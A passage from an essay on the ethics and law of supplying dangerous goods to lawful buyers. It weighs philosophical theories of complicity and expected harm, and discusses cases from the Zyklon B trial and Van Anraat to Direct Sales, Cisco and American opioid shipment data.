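Trust in a buyer also becomes less reliable over time. Christensen notes in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* that a state supporting rebels can withdraw its troops and aircraft if the rebels begin to attack civilians, but can't recall weapons it has sent. Governments can change in the same way after a purchase. A seller of durable goods therefore has to trust the buyer, and perhaps an unknown successor, for as long as the goods will last. A supplier that delivers in stages, or provides a service it can stop, needs to trust the buyer only until its next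 chance to reconsider.

Sellers may reply that they are poor judges of their customers. The philosopher MacIntosh develops an unusual version of this reply in *The Sniper and the Psychopath*. He argues that it is usually unclear which side in a conflict is right, and that prejudice and self-interest distort people's judgments. He thinks ability to pay is a better guide, because societies that respect rights and the rule of law tend to become richer. He concludes that a company that sells its best weapons to whoever can afford them will on the whole help the better side.

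MacIntosh's argument defends selling to anyone with money. It undermines the legitimate-customer defense by implying that a buyer's reputation is an unreliable guide, but it is not very convincing. MacIntosh considers a cruel government that grows rich by discovering natural resources, and answers that better societies will eventually overcome it. He admits that "eventually" is hard to define, and many people could die in the meantime. He also allows that one might accept a rule of selling only to virtuous buyers, except where neither side has the better claim. His skepticism is more persuasive about buyers' causes than about their conduct, because a company may be unable to tell which side in a border dispute is right, but it can usually find out whether a police force has fired on crowds.

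### The buyer's authority over use

Customers normally decide what to do with what they buy. A bookseller doesn't ask how a reader will use a novel, and most people would find the question rude. Christensen suggests that weapons are different because they are "other-affecting products", which people buy to injure, deter or intimidate someone else, whereas a novel or a pizza mainly affects the buyer. Ownership alone can't give the buyer the right to impose a product's effects on other people.

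A state can base its claim to weapons on more than ownership. Christensen argues that every person has a right to physical safety, which gives states a duty to protect their citizens, and that they need weapons to do it. Some states can't make adequate weapons, so a total ban on the trade would leave their people exposed. If such a state may buy weapons, someone must also be permitted to sell them. The argument extends to countries that could make weapons but would do so inefficiently, since they have a good reason to buy abroad.

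This is the strongest case for deferring to a lawful buyer, but the state's authority comes from its duty to protect people and does not extend to using weapons against those who have done nothing to make themselves targets. Christensen's main example is Uzbekistan, which the United States supplied with large quantities of arms after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because of its help against terrorism. In 2006 the US State Department reported systematic torture and abuse by Uzbek security forces. Although the buyer was a recognized government and a partner of the seller's own state, Christensen concludes that states that arm such regimes become complicit in their crimes, and that private citizens have the same duty not to arm them.

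Defenders will object that if each company decides for itself when a government has exceeded its authority, private firms may end up overriding elected leaders. But refusing a sale overrides no one, since no state has a right to buy from a particular company. Some arms makers also influence the government decisions they claim to defer to. In *Assessing Arms Makers' Corporate Social Responsibility*, Byrne describes companies that won contracts through lobbying and campaign contributions, and calls Boeing the most important single influence on American policy toward China at the time. A company that has pressed its government to approve a sale can't credibly present the approval as an independent judgment on the buyer.

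A private company has much less authority than a state. It has a right to run its business and risk its own money, but it has no general duty to protect the public that would entitle it to choose which dangers the public faces. People who live near an explosives factory can't vote out its directors, and people who would be harmed by a larger accident may live in another country. Shareholders can replace the directors, but they also receive the profits, so their approval does not count as consent from everyone else.

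A government can delegate authority to a company. A contractor hired to guard a military base, for example, may use force within the terms of its contract. An operating license can also delegate authority if officials examined the danger and decided on the public's behalf that it was acceptable. The absence of a law does not amount to such a decision, because a legislature may have left an activity unregulated only because it is new or because lawmakers couldn't agree. The company's conduct is then lawful, but nobody with authority over public safety has approved the risk.

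A company might also appeal to the good it hopes to do, such as curing diseases. Christensen considers a driver taking a dying man to the hospital. The driver may go faster than usual and expose others to somewhat more danger, but must still take care. Similarly, a valuable purpose can justify a larger risk, within limits. But it doesn't entitle the company to decide how much danger everyone else must accept, so its suppliers can't simply defer to its decision as they might to a state's decision about its borders.

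### What a check of standing removes

The most practical argument for the defense is that checking buyers prevents harm. It often does, because a check can exclude sanctioned people, front companies, known criminals and resellers. The value of checking depends on how much of the total danger comes from such buyers.

Dangers can be compared by their expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, or the average loss over a very large number of similar cases. In an invented example, a sale carries a 10% chance of a misuse that kills 10 people and a 0.1% chance of an accident that kills a million. The misuse is 100 times as likely, but its expected harm is 1 death, while the accident's is 1,000. A check of the buyer's standing that prevented 90% of misuse but had no effect on accidents would reduce the total expected harm from 1,001 deaths to 1,000.1.

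| Danger (invented figures) | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths without the check | Expected deaths with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Accident | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | | | 1,001 | 1,000.1 |

The check works well but lowers total expected deaths by less than 0.1%. Even a perfect check would prevent only one expected death, the same as a safety measure that reduced the chance of the accident from 0.1% to 0.0999%. The conclusion holds even if the figures are far off, since the accident would have to be 1,000 times less likely for the two dangers to be equal.

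These numbers don't fit every product. A rifle can't cause an accident that kills a million people, and most of the harm from rifles comes from people who fire them on purpose, so a gun dealer who checks the buyer is addressing the main danger. The example is relevant to goods whose approved use could go very badly wrong. Whether a particular product is like that depends on facts about the product, not on the arithmetic.

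One objection is that a deliberate killing is worse than an accidental death, so the two shouldn't be counted equally. That may be right, but in this example a death from misuse would have to be 1,000 times worse than an accidental one to make the two dangers equal. A better objection is that reputable buyers may also be more careful. If selling only to them halved the chance of an accident, it would reduce expected deaths by 500, far more than the check does by preventing misuse.

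Whether a buyer's good standing is evidence of safety depends on what that standing is based on. A license to store explosives may be good evidence if an inspector visits the site before granting it. A company's registration, famous name and lack of sanctions are weak evidence that it stores explosives safely. Large, respected buyers may also run bigger operations, where a single accident can do more damage. A seller worried about accidents should therefore ask the buyer directly about its safety practices.

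*Novus Actus and Beyond* describes a British case that illustrates the difference between having a license and acting safely. An unlicensed, uninsured man was driving carefully and within the speed limit when a driver who was exhausted and high on heroin swerved into his path and was killed. The Supreme Court held that the unlicensed man had not caused the death, because there was no fault in how he drove. By the same reasoning, a license would not have made bad driving safe.

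Arms makers seem to understand the limits of trusting respectable people with weapons, at least on their own premises. Byrne found that General Dynamics banned weapons from its workplaces. The ban covered people the company had chosen to hire, many of whom could presumably own a gun legally. It still makes sense, because a weapon at work creates some danger whoever brings it in.

### Two theories of complicity

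None of the four arguments settles whether a seller can be complicit in what its customer does. In *Complicity*, the legal scholar James Stewart defines complicity as "responsibility for helping". Philosophers disagree about what makes one helper more blameworthy than another, and the buyer's standing matters much more in some of their accounts than in others.

In their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin list several factors for judging complicity. The first is how bad the main wrong is. The second is how responsible the helper is for helping, which depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, both that the act would contribute and that what it contributed to was wrong. The third is how much the help contributed. Help counts for more if it was essential, irreversible, or close to the wrong in the chain of events, or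 if the helper took part in the planning. The last factor is whether the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

Lepora and Goodin combine these factors in a formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the formula shows how they interact. Suppose a company maintains fighter jets for a recognized government, whose air force then bombs civilians. The buyer's standing mainly affects what the company had reason to know, which is part of the responsibility factor. It doesn't make the bombing any less bad or the jets any less necessary to it. Because the responsibility factor multiplies everything else, a company that reasonably knew nothing of the danger deserves little or no blame.

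This supports the notice version of the defense and counts against the absolute version. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 1, that the company's responsibility is 0.1 when it signs the contract with a respected government. The badness of the bombing is 0.9, the company's contribution is 0.3, and the company does not share the air force's purpose. Its blame is then 0.027. When reliable reports of the attacks appear, the company continues the maintenance, and its responsibility rises to 0.8. Its blame for this further help is 0.216, eight times as much, even though the government still has its licenses and recognition.

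In a 2000 book also called *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz puts less weight on the difference each person makes. Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it. His best-known example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference to the destruction, but each crew meant to do its share of a joint attack. Kutz holds each crew accountable for the whole attack, though not necessarily to the same degree as the commanders.

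Many sellers don't take part in their customers' projects in this sense. Christensen observes that an arms exporter's plan is often just to make money, and that the plan has succeeded once the sale is complete. If rebels destroyed the weapons the next day, the exporter would still have achieved its aim. On Kutz's account such a seller is not a participant, and it makes little difference whether the customer is a democracy or a warlord. The seller may still be to blame for taking a reckless risk, but that would need a separate argument.

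A long-term partner, by contrast, may well intend to do its part in a joint effort if it designs equipment for the customer's project, sends engineers to help run it and earns more as the project grows. Companies tend to be more willing to enter such partnerships, and to announce them proudly, when the customer is respectable. A customer's good reputation can thus lead to closer participation by the supplier, and so to more responsibility under Kutz's theory if the project turns out to be wrong.

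### When the buyer wrongs no one

Complicity normally requires a wrongdoer. Suppose a research company follows every rule and takes every reasonable precaution, but its work still causes an accident that kills thousands. If the company has wronged no one, its supplier has no wrong to be complicit in. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, the badness of the main wrong is zero. A customer's blamelessness therefore appears to be an even better defense for the supplier than the customer's good standing, since it would clear the supplier completely.

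A company that means well, breaks no law and has a clean record may still not be an innocent buyer, because it can wrong people just by imposing a serious risk on them without an adequate reason. Similarly, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people he endangered. If a company does impose such a risk, its supplier may be complicit, whether or not an accident ever happens.

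Sometimes the buyer is innocent only because the seller has withheld information. A manufacturer may know that its chemical becomes unstable in hot weather and not tell a factory that stores it outdoors. If the chemical explodes, the manufacturer is plainly to blame and the factory is not. This conclusion doesn't require a theory of complicity. Even under Hart and Honoré's rule, the factory's uninformed choice does not break the causal link between the manufacturer and the harm.

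The puzzle is harder when each buyer knows the risk and has a good enough reason to take it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company supplies 100 buyers, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster. Each buyer might reasonably consider its own risk acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 9.5%. The supplier has helped to create all of this combined risk, which is far larger than any single buyer's, and may be the only party able to see it.

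A supplier doesn't necessarily act wrongly just because the risks from all its sales add up to a large one. A company that sells millions of cars can be certain that some will kill people, and most of us think it is acceptable to sell them to ordinary drivers. The benefits add up along with the dangers, and most of the people at risk share in those benefits. But we also expect a carmaker to do what individual drivers can't, such as studying crashes across the whole fleet and recalling a model with faulty brakes. A supplier with many careful customers has a similar duty to watch for dangers that no single customer can see.

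It therefore seems better to treat the seller and buyer as jointly imposing a risk than to look for a wrong by the buyer and assign the seller a share of it. The buyer could not run the dangerous process without the goods, and the seller supplies them knowing what the process is. People exposed to the danger can ask both to justify it. Neither has wronged anyone if the risk is justified. Otherwise, the seller must answer for its own decision to help create it, even if the buyer was lawful and sincere.

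Even when a risk is justified, someone may have to pay for the harm it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes responsibility for causing a harm from responsibility that comes from bearing the risk of it. An employer, for example, may have to pay for damage that an employee does at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A legislature could likewise require suppliers of very dangerous goods to help compensate the victims of an accident for which nobody was to blame.

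## How courts have treated sellers with lawful buyers

Courts use narrower tests of complicity than philosophers do. To hold a seller liable for a customer's crime, a prosecutor or victim usually has to show that the seller aided and abetted it, which means giving real help with a guilty state of mind. Legal systems differ on what state of mind is required. The strictest test requires that the seller wanted the crime to succeed, while others require only that the seller knew what the buyer would do. A civil negligence claim may require only proof that a careful seller would have foreseen the harm.

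The buyer's legal status is not itself an element of any of these tests, but a seller can offer the buyer's license or official status as evidence that it had no guilty knowledge. The court weighs this against the other evidence. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Kanetake and Ryngaert apply the tests to arms exporters. They argue that an exporter could be an accomplice to an international crime if it knew of the buyer's crimes, or could not have been unaware of them, and its sales significantly raised the risk of more. A negligence claim would also require a close enough connection between the company and the victim to make the harm reasonably foreseeable.

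### Sellers whose buyer was a state

During the Second World War, the Hamburg firm Tesch & Stabenow arranged sales of Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. Its customers included the German army and the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the concentration camps. The SS also used the gas to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and its senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, for supplying the gas knowing it would kill Allied nationals.

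The buyer was an arm of the German state, and the product had an important lawful use in wartime. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material with "quite legitimate purposes" was not a war crime. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members that they had to be sure of three facts, none of which concerned the buyer's official status: that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing people.

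The trial therefore depended on whether Tesch knew the gas was being used to kill people. A former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had seen a travel report in which Tesch advised the army on killing Jews with the gas and offered to train SS men to do it. He said he had copied out the details but burned his note the next day. A stenographer said Tesch had told her that year that the gas was being used on people. In *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, Tesch swore that nobody had told him this and that he knew nothing of the "huge deliveries" to Auschwitz. The firm's sales records, filed with his statement, show 7,479 kilograms going there in 1942 and 12,175 in 1943. Sachsenhausen, the next-largest buyer among the camps listed, received 1,438 and 2,914 kilograms in those years.

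Weinbacher's lawyer countered these figures by arguing that killing people took far less gas than killing insects, so the murders would hardly have shown up in the orders. Auschwitz was also a very large camp. The judge advocate thought the prosecution's strongest point was that Tesch, as a competent businessman, must have known every detail of his business.

The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and both were hanged. There was no direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew, but he ran the firm for up to 200 days a year while Tesch traveled, and he earned a commission on its profits. The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had advised that if Drosihn could neither influence nor stop the shipments, knowing how the SS used the gas could not make him guilty.

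Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, to Iraq's government. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he bought more than 1,100 tons of it in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and supplied it to Iraq through companies in several countries. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against its own Kurdish population.

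Van Anraat's lawyer argued before the Dutch Supreme Court that Dutch courts couldn't try his client for supplying Saddam Hussein and his commander in northern Iraq, because they couldn't try the two men themselves. He said both had been members of a sovereign government and so were immune from trial in the Netherlands. The court dismissed the appeal in 2009.

Dutch law punishes anyone who deliberately provides the means for a crime, even if they do not share the criminal's aim. The appeal court found that Van Anraat had acted only for profit. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of a plan to destroy the Kurds as a group, or knowingly accepted a reasonable chance that one existed. It still convicted him of complicity in war crimes. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*,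 the court reasoned that he knew his chemical was going into mustard gas in a country at war, and that the army would use the gas in the ordinary course of events.

His excuse that someone else would have made the sales also failed. The trial judge rejected it outright, as Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reported, and Dutch law required only that his help had made the crimes easier. The excuse was also factually weak, because other suppliers had stopped selling to Iraq by 1984 as international pressure grew, and from 1985 the mustard gas program depended on him completely. His final sentence was sixteen and a half years. The appeal court said it wanted traders in weapons and their raw materials to know that without "increased vigilance" they could become involved in the most serious crimes.

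A second Dutch company, Melchemie, sold Iraq a larger tonnage but has so far not been held liable. It supplied 1,850 metric tons of thionyl chloride, another ingredient of mustard gas, to fill orders Iraq placed in 1982, 1983 and 1984. Iranian victims sued, and in November 2023 the District Court of The Hague ruled for the company because the victims had not shown that it knew, or should have understood, what Iraq was making. The victims' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, says in *Appeal hearing in case against Melchemie et al. regarding mustard gas attacks* (2026) that more evidence of the company's knowledge has emerged since the ruling. The appeal court heard the case in June 2026.

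Timing explains much of the difference between Van Anraat and Melchemie. NJCM's *Supreme Court of The Netherlands*, a summary of the final criminal judgment, records that Van Anraat knew from at least 1986 what his chemical was for and continued to ship it until 1988. In a civil judgment, the Court of Appeal of The Hague (2015) found that he had known since sometime in 1984, the year of Iraq's last order from Melchemie. Both companies sold to the same recognized government, but a supplier could be shown to know more about that customer in the later years.

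### A licensed doctor and some unlicensed distillers

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court considered sales to a buyer who was licensed to purchase morphine. John Tate was a registered physician in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people. He bought morphine by mail from Direct Sales, a registered wholesaler in Buffalo, New York, using the official order form each time. He then passed the drug to addicts and dealers.

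The average American doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets of morphine a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate ordered 79,000 half-grain tablets, more than 170 times what the average doctor needed over the same period. By late 1939 he was receiving enough for 400 average doses a day. He had earlier bought a range of medicines from the company, but in his last two years as a customer he ordered almost nothing except morphine.

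Direct Sales also had an official warning. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina's *United States v. Direct Sales Co* (1942), a federal narcotics agent named Bransky visited the company in August 1936 with a list of 204 doctors convicted of narcotics offenses. With the company's permission, he checked the list against its sales records and found that 55 of the doctors were customers, at a time when the country had more than 1,350 wholesalers. The company's officers replied that they sold only to registered buyers using order forms and had no way of knowing what became of the drugs.

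That was an almost pure legitimate-customer defense, but what the company did next made it hard to believe. It agreed to stop listing morphine in lots of 5,000 tablets and to sell no more than 1,000 on a single form. When Tate ordered 1,100, it sent him 1,000 and a letter telling him to use a separate form for the rest. The letter came with a red sticker encouraging him to think of his future needs and take advantage of the discounts. When the government later asked for an end to discounts on narcotics, the company dropped the discount and lowered the listed price by the same amount.

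The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate. The justices said the company was claiming that a signed order form gave it "a complete immunity", whatever the doctor did with the drugs. They pointed out that such a rule would legalize even a written contract to supply a doctor's illegal trade, as long as he filled in the forms. The ruling directly rejected the absolute version of the defense. The same issue of licensed buyers and implausible quantities returned decades later in the opioid litigation.

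Direct Sales had relied on an earlier U.S. Supreme Court case, *United States v. Falcone* (1940). Five dealers had supplied sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers near Utica, New York. At least one of them seems to have understood his customer well, since a witness overheard him refusing a distiller credit because "your business is too risky". An appeals court threw out the five men's convictions, and the justices upheld its decision. They held that knowing a customer makes illegal liquor is not the same as knowing that he has conspired with others to make it, and that nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing that it exists.

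The buyers' legal status cannot explain these two results, because the supplier lost in the case where the buyer, Tate, was a registered doctor, and the suppliers won in the case where the buyers were criminal distillers.

The court attributed the difference partly to the type of goods. Anyone may buy sugar, so a large order for it is weak evidence of the buyer's plans. Morphine was strictly controlled, and any that escaped the controls normally went to addicts. A sudden increase in a doctor's morphine orders was therefore much stronger evidence of crime than the same increase in a grocer's sugar orders. The court drew the same contrast between machine guns, whose normal private buyers were gangsters, and toy pistols or hunting rifles.

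The other difference was that Direct Sales had encouraged the purchases. It had promoted bulk sales with discounts and circulars, and its profits from Tate depended on his illegal trade. In a footnote, the court allowed that even a seller of restricted drugs might escape a conspiracy charge after a long series of sales to a buyer it knew to be breaking the law, as long as it did nothing to stimulate the purchases.

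### Services open to everyone, and licensed gun dealers

The customers at issue in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) were not legitimate. On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American law that allows claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their software recommended the group's posts to users.

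The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that to aid and abet, a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong so as to help make it succeed. It said judges should consider knowledge and assistance together, so that a weak showing on one requires a stronger showing on the other. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any of their billions of other users, and their software matched posts to people without regard to who had written them. The family also had not shown that the gunman used the platforms to plan the attack. The court said the result might differ if someone provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold very dangerous goods to a terrorist group, and it cited Direct Sales as a comparison.

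In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun companies over weapons that traffickers had carried across the border to drug cartels. The makers sold to licensed distributors, which sold to licensed dealers, and Mexico said that some of these dealers knowingly sold to people buying for the traffickers. A 2005 law protects the gun industry from lawsuits, with an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the makers had aided the dealers' illegal sales. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that the makers might know that some dealers were breaking the law, but Mexico had not tied the makers to particular illegal sales or shown that they gave the offending dealers any special help. The makers won because knowing in general that some unnamed minority of dealers broke the law, and failing to police them,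 did not amount to joining in their crimes, and not because the dealers were licensed.

### Cisco and the right to sue

The allegations against Cisco, a network equipment company, were much more specific. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has banned and persecuted since 1999, sued the company in 2011. They said Cisco had helped design and build the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that the authorities used to find believers, many of whom they then tortured.

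Justice Sonia Sotomayor set out the allegations against Cisco in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Cisco's chief executive allegedly met China's president and expressed support for the program's aims. The company allegedly promised in its marketing material in China to tailor the system to the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong, and called believers "viruses" in internal files. Engineers in California allegedly built tools that identified individual believers from patterns in their internet use, then maintained and expanded the system for years.

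Cisco has denied customizing its products for repression, and no court has tried the facts. At this stage of a lawsuit, judges assume the allegations are true and ask whether the law would then allow a claim.

On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that judges cannot recognize new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute. The statute, passed in 1789, lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners for violations of international law, but it does not specify who may sue for what. A 2004 decision had left judges a narrow power to recognize new claims. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress and that these cases interfere with foreign policy. The majority left in place only three types of claim known in the 18th century, which concern ambassadors, safe conducts and piracy.

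One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows a suit against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The majority read this as covering the torturer and not those who assist. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result, so the vote on this point was eight to one.

The court thus decided who may sue without considering whether Cisco had behaved well. Sotomayor noted that Cisco had not disputed, at this stage, that international law prohibits the abuses and recognizes liability for aiding them. She thought the earlier precedent allowed the case to proceed, particularly since Congress and the president had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. The majority acknowledged that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts" and suggested that the political branches or international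 bodies might provide redress.

A company that cites this decision as proof that its sales to a lawful government were acceptable is misusing it, because the majority's reasoning would apply equally to a supplier that had admitted everything it was accused of. The decision still has a large practical effect. The law firm White & Case writes in *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) that settlements in such cases, which have sometimes run to millions of dollars, may now decrease.

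### Unfinished cases over Yemen and Ukraine

*Cisco* also damaged the main American case about arms sales to Saudi Arabia. In March 2023, Yemeni survivors of two airstrikes on civilian gatherings, which together killed an estimated 189 people, sued Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics and Raytheon in a federal court in Washington. They accused the companies of aiding war crimes and extrajudicial killings. The *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* from Lockheed Martin and RTX, as Raytheon is now called, asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to The Flaw's *Victims in Court*, the main claims rest partly on the Alien Tort Statute. Claims of this kind can no longer succeed under that statute after *Cisco*, so any remaining claims must rest on other law.

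The European cases over Yemen are criminal complaints, which *Cisco* does not affect. In Italy, human rights groups accused managers of the bomb maker RWM Italia and senior export officials over an airstrike that killed a family. A judge in Rome closed that case in 2023, and the complainants took it to the European Court of Human Rights. In France, three groups filed a complaint in June 2022 asking for an investigation into whether Dassault Aviation, Thales and the missile maker MBDA France were complicit by supplying and maintaining the Saudi-led coalition's weapons. In February 2025, Baydas described the investigation as still in its early stages.

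If French prosecutors bring charges, the maintenance may matter more than the original sales, because a company that serviced aircraft after UN investigators reported on the airstrikes can hardly say it had no warning.

Chip companies face a different kind of claim, which concerns diversion. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics for negligence in Texas state courts over missile and drone attacks, alleging that the weapons contained the companies' parts. The plaintiffs say the companies ignored clear signs that resellers were passing chips to Russia despite export controls. A seller's natural defense is that it checked its buyers. If the plaintiffs succeed, chip companies will be legally expected to look beyond the first respectable buyer. But such a ruling would have little bearing on sales to approved customers that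 keep the chips and use them as agreed.

### What separates the outcomes

In the cases where sellers lost, the evidence of what they knew concerned a particular buyer. Direct Sales had Tate's orders and the agent's warning, and Van Anraat knew what Iraq was making. Twitter and Smith & Wesson knew only that some people among a great many were misusing what they provided. This pattern fits the notice version of the defense fairly well, in which a license or official status protects a seller until it learns something specific. But *Falcone* shows that notice may not be enough for a conviction, since the justices were willing to assume that the sellers knew about the illegal stills.

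Courts treated quantity mainly as evidence of what the seller knew, and only where they had something to compare it with. There was a known figure for how much morphine a country doctor needs, but nobody at the Hamburg trial could give an equally clear figure for how much pesticide a camp needs. The judges in The Hague did not find Melchemie's 1,850 metric tons persuasive. Quantity is a poor warning sign for goods that honest customers buy in ever larger amounts.

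Sellers have more difficulty defending themselves when they have tailored their goods or services to the buyer. Twitter's best argument was that it had done nothing special for the Islamic State. Plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had designed features for finding members of one religious group. Direct Sales tailored its service on a small scale when it told Tate how to arrange his orders. A supplier that negotiates individually with a few very large customers and adapts its product to their plans would have trouble presenting itself as a public platform like Twitter.

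Whether sellers wanted the victims to suffer mattered less than one might expect. Van Anraat cared only about money. The justices in *Direct Sales* required an intention to further the doctor's crime, but they inferred it from years of sales promotion and from profits that could come only from illegal use. An ordinary commercial motive can therefore count against a seller whose business depends on the buyer's wrongdoing.

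These cases are few and were decided in different countries under different laws, so they can't establish how much weight each factor carries. Two of the most prominent American cases ended before anyone had tested the facts. In all of the completed cases, the direct perpetrators acted deliberately. None concerned an accident at a lawful customer that was trying to avoid one. A claim over such an accident would probably be for negligence, where intent matters much less.

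### Why liability is a poor measure of blame

Sellers often escape liability for reasons that have nothing to do with their conduct. Congress may have shielded their industry, as it did for gun makers, or may never have given the victims a right to sue. Evidence also disappears over time, and the Iranian victims had to prove what a company knew some 40 years earlier. Kanetake and Ryngaert add that prosecutors may be reluctant to go after powerful corporations. And in the *Direct Sales* footnote, the Court accepts that some sellers who know about their customers' crimes will go free, because judges don't want conspiracy law to reach every careless or indifferent merchant. That is a sensible limit on punishment, but most people would still think badly of a pharmacist who supplied a doctor he knew was feeding addiction.

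Drosihn's acquittal raises a similar problem. He testified that he had seen things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity and had reported this to Tesch. If he had no power over the shipments, the court was right to acquit him. The court had no reason to decide whether he should have kept working for the firm.

Liability can also overstate a seller's guilt. In the Dutch case over thionyl chloride, the judges held a second company, formerly KBS Holland, liable to the Iranian victims. Newsday reported that they did so after the company failed to appear in court, so the ruling is weak evidence of what the company knew when it made its sales. A settlement is also weak evidence, because a company may pay to end an expensive case it would have won. A judgment under a law that requires no proof of fault is even weaker evidence of a seller's guilt.

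Court records are still useful for judging the defense, mainly because they preserve facts that companies would not have published. The order forms, shipping lists and internal letters in these cases reveal more about what the sellers knew than the verdicts do. The table lists the decided cases by date and marks allegations that no court tested.

| Case | Goods or service | Buyer's standing | What the seller knew | Legal test | Result |
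|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Falcone* (1940) | Sugar, yeast and cans | Illegal distillers | At most, that buyers ran illegal stills | Knowledge of the buyers' conspiracy | Sellers won |
| *Direct Sales* (1943) | Morphine | Registered physician | Orders far above medical need; official warning | Intent to further the buyer's crime | Seller lost |
| Zyklon B trial (1946) | Pesticide gas | The SS, an arm of the state | That the SS was killing people with the gas, as the court inferred | Supplying the gas while knowing its use | Two men hanged, one acquitted |
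| Van Anraat (2005–2009) | Thiodiglycol | Government of Iraq | Use in mustard gas, from 1986 at the latest | Deliberately providing the means for war crimes | 16.5 years in prison |
| *Taamneh* (2023) | Social media | Terrorist group on an open platform | That the group used the platforms (alleged) | Knowing and substantial assistance | Providers won |
| Melchemie (2023) | Thionyl chloride | Government of Iraq | Not proved | Knew or should have understood the use | Seller won; appeal heard in June 2026 |
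| *Smith & Wesson* (2025) | Guns | Licensed distributors and dealers | That some dealers sold illegally (alleged) | Knowingly aiding illegal sales | Makers won |
| *Cisco* (2026) | Surveillance technology | Government of China | That the system was for persecuting believers (alleged) | None applied, because the plaintiffs had no right to sue | Seller won |

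## What licensed buyers did with the goods

Court cases are a poor guide to how often lawful buyers cause harm, because victims and prosecutors pursue the worst ones. Testing the premise that such buyers seldom misuse dangerous goods requires records of many sales, including those that led to no harm. The American trade in opioid painkillers has left such records, but those of the arms trade are much sparser.

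Opioid pills pass from manufacturers to wholesale distributors and then to pharmacies, which dispense them to patients with a doctor's prescription. A statement at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) summarized the distributors' argument that they did not set demand and only filled orders for prescriptions that licensed doctors had written and licensed pharmacies had dispensed. In this version of the legitimate-customer defense, two licensed parties stand between the seller and the patient.

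### The federal shipment database

Under the Controlled Substances Act, everyone who makes, distributes, prescribes or dispenses opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and distributors may sell only to other registered parties. Companies must also report their transactions to a DEA database called ARCOS. The database became public in 2019 after a year of litigation by The Washington Post and the publisher of a West Virginia newspaper (CNN, 2019).

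The Washington Post (2019) analyzed shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone, which it reported made up three-quarters of the opioid pills shipped to pharmacies. Companies shipped 76 billion of these pills between 2006 and 2012, enough to give every person in the country 36 a year, according to WUSF's *Opioid Epidemic 'Road Map' Shows 76 Billion Pills Distributed* (2019). In *Overdoses soared even as prescription pain pills plunged*, Rich and Ovalle (2023) analyzed data through 2019 and found that shipments peaked at 12.8 billion pills in 2011.

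Because the law required companies to report every shipment, the database is nearly complete and gives true rates of supply. It does not record who took the pills or why, so it can't give a rate of misuse.

The supply was very uneven. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) describes one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 406 people, that received nearly 9 million opioid pills in two years. That is about 22,000 pills per resident, or roughly 30 a day. KALW (2018) reported that one regional distributor, Miami-Luken, supplied 5,624 pills per resident in 2008 alone.

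| Place | Period | Pills per resident per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2006–2012 | 36 |
| Cabell County, West Virginia | 2006–2014 | 94 |
| Mingo County, West Virginia | 2006–2009 | 274 |
| One pharmacy in Kermit, Mingo County | Two years | About 11,000 |

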